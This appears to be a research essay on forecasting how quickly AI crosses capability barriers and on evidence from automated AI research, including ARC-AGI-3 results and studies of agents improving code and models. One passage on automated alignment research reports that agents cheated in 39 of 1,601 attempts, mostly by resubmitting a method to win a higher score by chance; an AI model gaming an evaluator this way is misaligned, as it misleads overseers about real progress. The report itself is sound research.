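Fixing the memory did not bring Sol close to a perfect score either, so Astra must have improved in other ways. How much of the total gain is credited to memory and how much to the better model depends on which change comes first. The figures below use the maximum effort setting for Astra. They are only a rough guide because Sol's scores come from the public games and Astra's from the unpublished ones.

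| Order of changes | Gain from better memory | Gain from better model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory first | 25.0 points | 60.3 points |
| Model first | 35.9 points | 49.4 points |

Fixing the memory and upgrading the model raises the score from 13.3 to 98.6 per cent in either order. Someone who fixed the memory first would conclude that the model had been by far the bigger obstacle, while someone who upgraded the model first would credit memory with much more of the gain. There is therefore no unique way to assign each barrier a fixed share of the gain.

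Claude Opus 5's results are further evidence that abstraction was not the only obstacle. The model was very good at finding rules in examples, solving 90.4 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at its highest setting, but it scored only 30.16 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. NVIDIA reports that the same model, running inside AVO, achieved a perfect score across all 183 levels of the public games. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the settings and the games also differed. GPT-5.5 scored almost nothing in the standard harness but reached 50.2 per cent with NVIDIA's NOOA agent, at a cost of $17.85 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses.

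In spring 2026, a forecaster could reasonably have listed exploration, rule-finding, memory and planning as four barriers that kept AI from solving these games. But some of these apparent gaps in ability turned out to be engineering problems that developers could solve with existing parts, without training a new model. Listing what current systems fail to do is therefore a risky way to count barriers, and AI can cross some thresholds very quickly.

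These results do not show that the same methods will work outside games. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. By contrast, a person who joins a research group has to remember months of half-explained decisions, many of which nobody wrote down.

### Whether the four abilities are separate

Hendrycks and colleagues group three of the four abilities together. Their category of on-the-spot reasoning includes deduction, planning, the discovery of rules and ARC-AGI's puzzles, while long-term memory has its own components. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, deduction rose from 0 to 2 points out of 2, planning from 0 to 1 out of 1 and rule discovery from 0 to 2 out of 4, while the score for memory storage did not change. With only two models and such coarse scores, this is suggestive at best, but it is what one would expect if reasoning, planning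 and abstraction share a cause.

Memory, abstraction and planning can also improve together because they can rely on the same written notes. A model can write down a plan or a suspected rule just as it writes out its reasoning. In its notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra invented a shorthand that recorded where objects were, how the game worked and its next planned moves, so the same few lines served as memory, abstraction and plan. Training that makes such notes more accurate, or a harness that keeps them longer, should improve all three abilities.

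But progress in one ability does not always bring progress in others. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse than that model on a test of reasoning over long contexts. The firm soon rebuilt the index with harder tasks, so the unchanged score may partly reflect the old index's limits. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi found the later GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but in many ways less useful, though that is one user's impression.

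Reasoning, planning and abstraction look more like overlapping skills than separate barriers, and memory stored as text supports all of them. This weakens the case for expecting four thresholds to be crossed one after another. If one improvement raises several abilities at once, as may have happened with GPT-3, there are fewer thresholds left to cross, and crossing each one brings a larger gain in capability.

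Continual learning is the strongest candidate for a separate barrier, because it involves changing the weights and the other abilities improved greatly without it. That doesn't show whether achieving it would make all the other abilities jump. A fair test would give two copies of a model the same job for several months, one with the best available notes and the other with weights that keep changing as it works. If the second copy did only slightly better, continual learning would be one more useful improvement, but if its lead kept growing, the case that continual learning is the missing piece behind such a jump would be much stronger.

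## Calculating the time between crossings

To predict how quickly the remaining barriers would fall, a forecaster would need to know which barriers they are, how hard each one is, whether researchers have to remove them in order, and how much each crossing speeds up the work that follows. A small model can show how much the timing depends on these inputs. It starts from the same invented case as before, in which people need 24 months for each of four barriers, or 96 months if they have to remove them in order. The first gap runs from the start of the work to the first crossing.

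Now suppose that four teams work on the four barriers at the same time. If each search took exactly 24 months, AI would cross four thresholds at once. Real searches vary in length, so it is more realistic to assume that each team has the same chance of success every month, however long it has already been looking. The waiting times then follow an exponential distribution. If the average wait is 24 months, the chance of success is about 4 per cent a month. A team then has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within 24 months and a 14 per cent chance of still searching after 48.

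With four teams searching, the first success comes after 24/4 = 6 months on average. That leaves three teams, so the next success takes another 24/3 = 8 months, the one after that takes 12, and the last takes 24. The total is 50 months. The gaps get longer because fewer searches remain after each success, even though all the barriers are equally hard.

This happens only if the successful teams stop working. If they join the remaining searches, and research divides perfectly among all the teams, every gap averages 6 months and the total falls to 24 months. Research seldom divides that well. Chan and colleagues point out that additional researchers may duplicate each other's efforts or find that the most valuable work is hard to do in parallel.

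These figures are averages, and individual gaps vary widely. With four separate teams, the second gap is longer than the first on average, but it is shorter 43 per cent of the time. Even if the average gap stays the same, three consecutive gaps will be in shrinking order one time in six. Two or three shrinking gaps are therefore weak evidence of acceleration.

If nothing useful works until all four barriers have been removed, outsiders see no progress for 50 months and then one jump, much as in Bostrom's case of the long-delayed insight. Removing the early barriers can't speed up work on the later ones, because the system is no more useful even after three are gone. Anyone who expects barriers to fall faster and faster must therefore assume that removing each one makes the system more useful by itself.

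### Adding automation

Suppose again that the barriers have to fall in order, but that each crossing doubles the speed of research. The speed multiplier is then 1 for the first barrier, 2 for the second, 4 for the third and 8 for the fourth. The table shows the gaps between crossings, in months, under three assumptions about the barriers.

| Assumption | First gap | Second gap | Third gap | Fourth gap | Total |
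|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All barriers equally hard | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 45 |
| Equally hard, but 6 months of each cannot be hurried | 24 | 15 | 10.5 | 8.25 | 57.75 |
| Each barrier three times as hard as the last | 24 | 36 | 54 | 81 | 195 |

The rapid succession in the first row requires every crossing to speed up AI research by the same factor. Suppose instead that only one of the four new abilities is useful for research, and that it makes research eight times as fast. If that ability comes first, the gaps are 24, 3, 3 and 3 months, for a total of 33. If it comes last, the total is 96 months, the same as without automation. The gaps shrink at most once, and the order of the crossings can change the total nearly threefold.

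Shrinking gaps would not prove that each crossing had hastened the next, either. Research might double in speed every 12 months because of ordinary improvements in tools. The gaps would then be about 15, 8, 5.4 and 4.1 months, even if the crossings contributed nothing.

Parallel work also changes the pattern. If four separate teams start together and each crossing doubles the speed of those still searching, the expected gaps are 6, 4, 3 and 3 months. The last two gaps are equal because having one fewer team searching cancels out the gain in speed. The whole process takes only 16 months, which makes this the fastest case in the model, even though the gaps shrink more in another case.

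### Amdahl's law

In the second row of the table, training and testing take a fixed 6 of the 24 months. Faster research shortens only the other 18 months, so the gap is 6 + 18/s months, where s is the research speed multiplier. By the fourth barrier, research runs at eight times its original speed, but the gap has shrunk only by a factor of 2.9.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who was interested in how much faster a program runs when it is spread over many processors. If a share f of the work cannot be sped up and the rest goes s times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

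S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Here f is 1/4, so S approaches 1/f = 4 as s grows without limit. No amount of research ability can bring a gap below 6 months unless it also shortens the training and testing.

The ratio between successive gaps gives an early sign of this limit. When all the work speeds up, each gap is half as long as the one before. With 6 fixed months in each gap, the second gap is 63 per cent of the first, the third is 70 per cent of the second and the fourth is 79 per cent of the third. Someone who extrapolated from the first two gaps would therefore expect the later ones to be much shorter than they are.

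The same law applies to work that only people can do. If AI does half the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes twice as fast. At 90 per cent it goes 10 times as fast, and at 99 per cent 100 times. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up research far more than automating the first few, and could look like a threshold. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automation can set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks if it spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. They add that there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will slow research.

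### How long training takes

The model's fixed 6 months are arbitrary. A more realistic minimum gap is the length of a leading training run, which Chan and colleagues put at 3 months or more. With 3 fixed months instead of 6, the gaps in the second row become 24, 13.5, 8.25 and about 5.6 months, for a total of about 51 months. If a new method needs three consecutive full-sized training runs before it works, the minimum gap is 9 months.

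Epoch AI estimates from data on 38 leading language models that training runs have also lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects them to stop lengthening at around 9 months, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Leading models would reach that length in about 2027.

That limit comes from a tradeoff for a developer who wants the best possible system by a certain date. Starting earlier gives a longer run but locks in older methods. If efficiency improves at a continuous rate g per year, the result of a run lasting L years is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch estimates that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation for the same money. This makes g about 1.4, so the longest run worth doing lasts about 8.6 months.

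If automation made algorithms improve ten times as fast, g would rise to about 11.3 and the longest run worth doing would last only about a month. The 3-month floor therefore reflects current practice and may not hold once research speeds up. But a shorter run on the same hardware does less computation, and better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

Developers can avoid some full training runs. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving a finished model with further training, though they say it is unclear how far this can go. Changes to the harness are even quicker. Ord notes that an AI system might make them in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out soon if the model inside stays the same.

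Other crossings could take much longer than a training run. If a crossing requires far more computing power, researchers have to wait for someone to build it, and adding automated researchers would not speed up construction proportionally. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds around a year to the time between planning and completion.

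### When the barriers get harder

In the third row of the table, people alone would need 24 months for the first barrier and 72, 216 and 648 months for the next three, a total of 960 months, or 80 years. Automation cuts the total to 195 months, just over 16 years, but each gap is still 50% longer than the one before.

If D is the time it would take to cross a barrier at human pace and s is the research speed multiplier, the gap between crossings is D/s. A gap is shorter than the last one only if s has grown by a larger factor than D. In the third row, D triples while s doubles, so each gap is 3/2 times as long as the previous one. If both doubled, every gap would stay at 24 months.

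Close to this balance, the two outcomes would be very hard to tell apart from only four gaps, because ordinary chance variation would hide the difference. If speed doubles at each crossing and difficulty grows by a factor of 1.9, the gaps are about 24, 22.8, 21.7 and 20.6 months. If difficulty grows by a factor of 2.1, they are about 24, 25.2, 26.5 and 27.8 months. Over many crossings, the gaps shrink towards zero in the first case and grow without limit in the second.

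A fixed training time matters most when the barriers are fairly easy. Six months of training that cannot be sped up adds 12.75 months to the total, whether or not the barriers get harder. This increases the 45 months in the first row by 28 per cent, but the 195 months in the third by only 6.5 per cent. Slow training is therefore a strong objection to a forecast of four crossings in two years, but a weak one if the forecast allows twenty years.

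Difficulty can rise simply because researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first. Suppose the four barriers would take people 12, 24, 48 and 96 months, and that each crossing again doubles the speed of research. If researchers work from easiest to hardest, every gap is 12 months and they finish in 48. If they work from hardest to easiest, the gaps shrink from 96 months to 24, 6 and 1.5, but the work takes 127.5 months, more than two and a half times as long. A laboratory that wanted to finish sooner and could tell which barriers were easy would therefore start with those, and its crossings would be evenly spaced.

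### Hanson's hard steps

Nobody knows how hard the next barrier will be, and the gaps between past advances may be a poor guide to how long it will take to cross. Even if major advances have come about every three years, the next may not be due in three years. The economist Robin Hanson derived a result that supports this caution while studying the evolution of intelligent life. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) imagines someone who has one hour to pick five locks in sequence by trying combinations at random. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, so each lock is ten times as hard as the last. The person usually fails. The table shows what happens, on average, in the rare cases where all five locks open in time.

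| Lock | Usual average time | Average time if all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Two dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

The time left over at the end also averages about 14 minutes. The last lock is ten times as hard as the one before it, but the times in the successful attempts don't reflect this difference.

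This is because a success counts only if it comes unusually early. If f is the chance per hour of opening a lock, the probability density for opening it at time t is f × e^(−ft). For a very hard lock, ft stays close to zero throughout the hour, so the density is almost exactly f at every moment. For several hard locks, the joint density is f₁ × f₂ × f₃ and so on, which does not depend on how the hour is divided among them. Harder locks make success rarer, but when success comes, every division of the time is about equally likely. *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018) gives the average gap as W/(n + 1) for n hard steps in a period of length W.

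A hypothetical example shows the danger of predicting the next discovery from the timing of earlier ones. Suppose 2,000 fields of science are each funded for 60 years, and each needs to make two discoveries in order, with average waits of 600 and 6,000 years. The chance that a field makes both in time is roughly 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/2, or one in 2,000, so about one field will succeed. On average, its discoveries will come around years 20 and 40. A historian who studied only that field might predict a third discovery around year 60, even if the average wait for it were 60,000 years.

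Quick successes can be misleading in the same way. In *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), Hanson argues that life's early appearance on Earth doesn't show that it starts easily, because we could only have evolved on a planet where every necessary step happened in time. By the same logic, a barrier that AI researchers overcame quickly may have been hard, and they may have been lucky.

The history of life looks roughly as the result predicts, and Watson (2008) reached a similar conclusion about even spacing. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five steps that other researchers have proposed most often: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest are only two to three times the shortest.

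But perhaps, as Mills and colleagues propose, none of the steps was improbable, and each had to wait until the Earth's surface became suitable for it. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a disproof of it. If they are right, the spacing reflects how fast the environment changed, and we can infer little from it about how hard the steps were.

Computing power could have set the pace for AI in much the same way. Suppose each threshold requires ten times as much training compute as the last, and the necessary ideas are always ready by then. If training compute grows fivefold a year, AI will cross a threshold about every 17 months. If compute only doubles each year, the gap will lengthen to 40 months, even with the same barriers and researchers. A forecaster extending the earlier pattern would therefore need to know about chip supplies and budgets as well as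 research.

Hanson's result applies less strictly to AI than to life. Nobody would be here to notice if evolution had failed, but people can see which problems in AI remain unsolved, such as continual learning. Past advances in AI also may not have been lucky, in which case the gaps between them do contain some information about how hard they were. The result also assumes a constant chance of success, which is doubtful because the number of AI researchers has grown. Hanson's later post *New Hard Steps Results* reports that the statistician David Aldous extended the result to searches whose chance of success rises steadily from near zero, and to branching paths with many possible routes. Aldous also warned against relying too heavily on simple models.

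Even if luck played no part, the gaps between past breakthroughs reflect only the problems that researchers managed to solve. They leave out the problems that researchers have tried and so far failed to solve, and the next barrier is one of those. Regular gaps in the past are some evidence that the next gap will be similar if the next barrier is the same kind of problem, but not if it is a different kind.

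### Checking the inputs

Each input to the model can be wrong in a way that would eventually become visible.

| Input | Sign that the choice was wrong |
|---|---|
| The number of barriers | Systems have everything on the list and still cannot do the work, or they can do it without one of the items |
| Whether the barriers must fall in order | Teams make the advances in an unexpected order, or several at once |
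| Whether each crossing is useful by itself | Laboratories solve the listed problems, but users notice nothing until the last one |
| How much each crossing speeds up research | Similar research projects take as long after a crossing as before it |
| Time that cannot be hurried | Ideas are ready much sooner, but the gaps settle at about the length of training and testing |
| How fast the barriers get harder | Each success takes more failed attempts than the last, even as every attempt gets quicker |
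| Growth in computing power | The gaps change when spending on chips changes, with no change in research methods |

A forecaster cannot work out which input was wrong from the length of a gap alone. Suppose they expect the third gap to last 6 months, as in the first row of the automation table, but it lasts 10.5. Six months of fixed training and testing would explain the delay. So would a barrier 1.75 times as hard as expected, because it would take people 42 months, and 42/4 is 10.5.

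The two explanations give different forecasts for the fourth gap. If training and testing caused the delay, the gap should shorten to 8.25 months. If the barriers have started to get harder and the fourth is 1.75 times as hard again, it would take people 73.5 months and the gap would be about 9.2 months. That difference of one month is too small to distinguish from ordinary luck, but the forecasts differ more for later gaps. Fixed training and testing time would keep every gap at 6 months or more, while barriers that keep getting 1.75 times as hard would eventually allow much shorter gaps, as long as research speed kept doubling. The forecaster would need the laboratory's records of how it spent the 10.5 months, particularly how much of that time it spent on ideas that failed, to learn which explanation is right before then.

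## What automated research has found so far

How quickly barriers to AI progress are overcome depends partly on how well AI systems can do the research. That research includes improving a method to raise its score, diagnosing what limits a system, and devising a new approach. So far, AI systems have done best at improving methods and worst at devising new approaches to questions whose answers no program can score.

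### How automated search works

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google introduced in 2025, is a good example of automated improvement. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe a loop with four steps:

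1. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs found so far and asks a language model to change them.
2. It compiles and runs the new programs.
3. The evaluator scores each one.
4. AlphaEvolve adds the highest-scoring correct programs to its collection and starts again.

It also keeps the collection somewhat varied, for example by evolving several separate populations, so that the search does not refine only one idea.

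The search can succeed even if most of the language model's proposals are useless, because the evaluator rejects them. But each proposal has to be quick to test. Testing 1,000 programs one after another takes about three and a half days if each test takes five minutes, and 250 years if each test is a three-month training run.

The score also has to be reliable. Suppose a search tries 150 equally good methods, and chance typically moves each score up or down by a point. The winner will look about 2.6 points better than average. A longer search makes this error larger because it has more chances to produce a lucky score.

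Writing a good evaluator can be a research project in itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide the system to valid solutions.

### Improving a method against a score

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) collects many of the results. Google reports that AlphaEvolve sped up a key piece of the code for training its Gemini models by 23 per cent. It also found a better way to schedule computing jobs, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power worldwide. These are valuable gains on systems that Google already had strong reason to optimise, but speeding up one part of training reduces the total time by much less. If that code accounted for 5 per cent of training time, for example, the speedup would shorten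 training by only about 1 per cent.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve code that trains a small language model. Over about two days it tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he did not consider them ground-breaking. Most adjusted existing settings, and some only changed the random seed, which suggests that the agent kept some changes because they scored well by chance.

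The most dramatic figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times as fast.

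This is good evidence that models have become much better at the task, because the task stayed the same. Anthropic points out that the size of the speedup itself means little, since it depends on how inefficient the original code was. In a different benchmark, an agent made one calculation 142 times as fast just by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard mathematical library.

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives a better idea of how AI's improvements compare with people's. Contestants try to train a small model to the level of GPT-2 as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Cunningham and Shetty give the gains from some of the changes:

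| Change | Kind of change | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Several known techniques added together | Imported from other projects | 32% |
| FlexAttention | Imported from another project | 30% |
| Muon, a new way of adjusting the model's parameters | Original research | 21% |
| Extra connections between layers | Adapted from image recognition | 8% |
| Faster library calls | Standard optimisation, found with AI | About 1.2% |
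| Two chip operations combined into one | Standard optimisation, found with AI | About 0.9% |

The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because its contributions came late in the contest, after people had found many of the easy improvements. Still, Muon has been used outside the contest to train models with up to a trillion parameters, and none of the AI contributions looks likely to be used that widely.

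In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted all the public data they could find. Discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but improvements to algorithms had not accelerated dramatically. AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, so the public record could understate the change.

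### Repairing known faults

Developers often know what is wrong with a model but not how to fix it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find fixes. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each one, a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model to behave better.

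Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a team could keep making attempts for up to 48 hours. The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much the new method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, so going from 60 to 80 per cent counted as closing half the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

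The agents improved all ten behaviours. Their top methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept their benefits on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a control experiment, agents that optimised only one benchmark did not find a method that generalised.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed 30 methods covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each researcher had up to eight hours to write down one idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 scored attempts. The comparison therefore shows that many tested ideas beat one untested idea, which would probably also be true if people had produced them all. Automation does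 make the attempts cheaper, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers received $150.

The agents did not explore widely. For the problem of models agreeing with users, 98 per cent of their methods took the same basic approach, taken from the existing literature. Starting from a human idea did not help in the 30 runs that began with one. The monitors also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, which an unreliable evaluator makes possible.

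In an experiment closer to recursive improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and tested over 50 sets in around 60 hours. With the best set, the early version scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training. So a model can help improve a somewhat stronger one, at least on faults that people have already identified.

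### Finding out what is wrong

In that study, people did the diagnosis by choosing the ten faults and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues write that agents without benchmarks "have nothing to hill-climb against". Diagnosis matters because even a good search wastes time if it addresses the wrong problem. For example, when models were failing at ARC-AGI-3, a laboratory that looked only for better abstraction would have missed the large gains from letting the models keep their earlier reasoning.

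AI can diagnose some faults well. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the debugging option responsible in about two hours. An engineer would normally need two to three days. The problem was hard, but the results were easy to check because a job either crashed or did not. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

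Anthropic also tested how well models choose the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer better than the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent.

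But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers take a wrong turn at one decision in ten, a model that wins 64 per cent of those decisions and 20 per cent of the rest will do better than the researcher only about a quarter of the time. Such a model could be useful as a second opinion, but it could not yet replace the researcher's judgement.

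### Devising a new approach

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of open-ended research. It used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model credits, additional money for chips and full access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

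Both reviewers rejected the agent's work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Their first ideas were also reasonable and similar to the authors' own early ideas.

The agents ran into trouble when those ideas did not work immediately. The agent studying data changes tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, based on small tests on artificial data. It then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had looked for could not work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5, having tried only one of the three it had intended to compare.

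Both agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviews identified many of the faults that the authors later found. In 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims instead of starting again, although each used less than half of its model credits.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model. This time the agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days, but it made most of the same mistakes.

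The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The core team also says it was already sceptical of imminent runaway self-improvement. The agents had to produce a paper, so they could not simply report that they had failed. It is still hard to blame the result on biased reviewers, because the logs show that the agents' own reviewer also kept rejecting the drafts. A more serious limitation is that stronger models have appeared since, and the team plans to test some of them.

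Agents do much better on open questions when their results are scored. In a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They tried to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

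This contrast suggests that evaluating ideas is a bigger obstacle than coming up with new ones. An agent with a score can tell at once that an idea has failed and try another. Without a score, it has to judge whether the idea was bad or the test was too weak, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment judged badly. Two participants in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would have trouble telling good ones from bad.

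### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a useful test of whether AI can find what people have missed. Nobody knows the answers to open problems, so a model cannot have memorised them, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Checking takes little computation and is very reliable, but the result is only pass or fail, so it doesn't show whether a failed attempt was close. In a search for faster code, by contrast, each partial improvement can be measured.

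Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI systems on 68 conjectures from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose the conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from 652 that were still open. Each system had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3 per cent).

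Two solutions in 68 attempts is a low score but an impressive result, because Bloom included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Running all 68 attempts costs at most $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month, and the page links to OpenAI's Lean proofs, which others can check by machine. This total is not comparable with Astra's 2, because it includes solutions by anyone, human or AI, with no limit on money, time or attempts. But it does show that surviving one fixed-budget test is weak evidence of how long a problem will remain open.

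Mathematicians have judged some other results themselves. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a 2019 conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had tried several times to prove. After an AI solved it, Brian decided to write up the solution for publication, possibly with further work based on the AI's ideas. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) credits AI with a highly significant contribution to the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

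These results are strong evidence that AI can do more than tidy up what people have already done. They are weaker evidence about whether it can remove barriers in AI, because the mathematicians had already stated each question precisely. A claim such as "this system learns from experience as well as a person does" can't be written in Lean and checked by a computer.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty explain the mixture of successes and failures by comparing research to picking apples. An AI is like a robot that picks quickly but cannot reach the top of the tree, while people are slower but can eventually reach everything. If λ is the share of apples within the AI's reach, the share left on the tree is:

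λ × e^(−pH − qA) + (1 − λ) × e^(−pH)

H and A are the amounts spent on human and AI picking, and p and q are the rates at which people and AI find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. The table shows an invented case in which the AI can reach 60 per cent of the apples and finds them five times as fast as people do (λ = 0.6, p = 1, q = 5).

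| Amount spent | Apples left if people pick alone | Apples left if the AI picks alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 45% |
| 1 | 37% | 40% |
| 2 | 14% | 40% |
| 3 | 5% | 40% |

The AI starts far ahead of people, but once it has picked the 60 per cent of apples within its reach, more spending on it brings nothing. The best plan in this case is to use the AI until half the apples are gone and then switch to people. At that point, only 10 per cent of the original apples are still unpicked and within the AI's reach, while people can pick any of the remaining 50 per cent. The AI finds the apples it can reach five times as fast, but people have five times as many to choose from, so the next apple costs the same either way.

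The result of a test of AI research depends heavily on the starting point. An agent can appear highly capable on code that only people have optimised, but useless on the same code after another agent has worked on it. Cunningham and Shetty very roughly estimate that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm as much as a professional would in a week to a month, though running the agent twice would not double the improvement.

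For capability thresholds, the model predicts that AI would cross several in quick succession and then take longer to reach the next. Suppose ten barriers remain and present AI systems can solve six of them. Those six might be solved within months, but progress on the other four would continue at a human pace until a new generation of AI could solve harder problems. Extrapolating from the first six would therefore overestimate the speed of later progress. The mathematician Terence Tao expects a similar pattern with the Erdős problems, with each big advance in AI models bringing a few more solutions.

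In a second version of the model, the robot grows β centimetres for each apple it picks, and each extra centimetre of height puts f more apples within reach. With the AI working alone, progress sustains itself only if β × f is greater than 1. If the product stays at 0.8, an initial gain of 10 centimetres leads to another 8, then 6.4 and so on, and growth levels off at a total of 50 centimetres. If it stays at 1.1, each gain is larger than the last. Nobody has measured β or f for AI research.

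Some evidence suggests that the reach of automated research is rising quickly. *TasteVal* (2026) measures AI systems' judgement about experiments and expresses it as a compute multiplier. Before GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the ECI. Since then it has doubled every 4.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.1 to 8.8. At the recent pace of about 15 ECI points a year, this change shortens the doubling time from about a year to under four months. But judgement about experiments may not include knowing when to abandon a whole project, which is where the agents in the NeurIPS experiment went wrong.

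The model leaves out several things that would change the pattern. A human discovery can put new apples within the AI's reach, as when people invent a type of network with dozens of settings to tune. AI can also help people pick faster. Both would add progress between bursts, and Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth for reasons like these. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the model treats AI labour as abundant, although AI systems have to share a limited number of chips.

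### Are the remaining barriers searchable?

The optimistic case for automation is that most past progress came from combining known ideas and testing the results, and an automated laboratory could try far more combinations than people have time for. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. The speedrun supports this, since the two largest gains in the table came from techniques that already existed elsewhere. Even the Transformer was partly a recombination, because older networks already used attention, its central mechanism.

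An idea that combines known parts can still be hard to find. The number of possible combinations is enormous, and the Transformer's advantage was much smaller at small scale, where testing takes little compute. Easy combinations also run out. Tadepalli gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data, each of which researchers could discover only once.

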